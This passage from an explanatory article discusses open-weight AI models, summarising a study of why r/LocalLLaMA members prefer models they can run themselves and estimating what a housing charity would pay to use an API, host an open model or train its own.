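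Moonshot needs chips to serve its customers. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and three days later stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let companies with spare chips run the model and charge for it.

### What people who run their own models want

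Lee, Howison and colleagues (*Open AI in the Wild*, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted the posts by topic with software, and closely read 134 of the most discussed posts with 2,270 comments.

Members disagreed about what "open" means. Those the researchers call purists wanted the training data and code as well, so that anyone could rebuild the model, while pragmatists were happy with anything useful they could download. Across the forum, people said they valued reliability, privacy, freedom from a company's content rules, the ability to adapt a model, and protection from platforms that change or withdraw a service. The difficulty of learning a scattered set of tools put people off, as did the better performance of closed models, for instance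 in languages other than English.

These are mostly reasons to want independence from a supplier. The forum attracts enthusiasts, one researcher did all the coding, and popular posts may not reflect what quieter members think, so the findings don't describe the typical user of an open model. But they suggest that the people most committed to open models value not needing a company's permission. Downloading a model gives them that more easily than it gives them a say in what the company does.

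### What independence would cost a small charity

A housing charity might receive 10,000 letters a year from tenants and want AI to summarise each one and draft a reply. It could pay for an API, run an open model itself, or train its own.

On a set of demanding test tasks, Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 cost $0.47 a task and a leading closed system cost $2.75, according to the newsletter article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At those prices, the charity would pay $4,700 a year for an open model hosted by someone else, or $27,500 for the closed one. Letters are probably easier than the test tasks, so the real bills should be lower.

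To run a model itself, the charity needs hardware and someone to look after it. If a computer with one good graphics card costs $5,000 and lasts four years, and a technician costs $400 a day for two days a month, the total is about $11,000 a year, mostly for the technician. A large server might cost $300,000, which over four years and with a half-time engineer at $60,000 a year comes to $135,000 a year. The server would cost less than the closed API only if the charity handled more than about 49,000 letters a year, and less than the hosted open model only above about 287,000. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on an index of general ability, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below.

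Training costs far more. According to Epoch AI, training the smaller version of gpt-oss took 5.5 × 10^23 calculations. If a rented chip does 1.2 × 10^18 useful calculations an hour and costs $2 an hour, the final training run would take about 460,000 chip-hours and cost $0.9 million. A model like Kimi K2.5 would cost nearly $10 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed attempts.

| Option | Rough cost | What the charity no longer depends on | What it still depends on |
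|---|---|---|---|
| API | $4,700 to $27,500 a year | Its own machines and engineers | The provider's prices, rules and access to tenants' letters |
| Open model on its own machines | $11,000 to $135,000 a year | Any company's permission to keep using the model | The developer, for the next version; a technician |
| Its own model | $0.9 million to $10 million, plus staff and data | Another developer's choices about data and behaviour | The owners of the chips; specialist engineers |

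Price is usually the charity's smallest concern with the API. If it had relied on Fable 5 in June 2026, it would have lost the service for more than two weeks because of an order unrelated to housing. Renting an open model would partly protect it because it could switch hosts, but each host would still see the letters, which describe tenants' debts, illnesses and disputes.

If the charity ran the model itself, the letters would stay private and no provider could withdraw the service. Open release has clearly made this kind of independence available, because without published weights the charity would have to rent a model or spend about a million dollars on one. The cheapest version would still be good enough for many letters, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the previous frontier within a year.

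Training its own model from scratch would let the charity decide what the model learns, such as recent housing law or the languages its tenants speak. It could get most of that control much more cheaply by training an open model further on its own examples, though it would inherit whatever the original developer built in. If it did train from scratch, it would probably rent the chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
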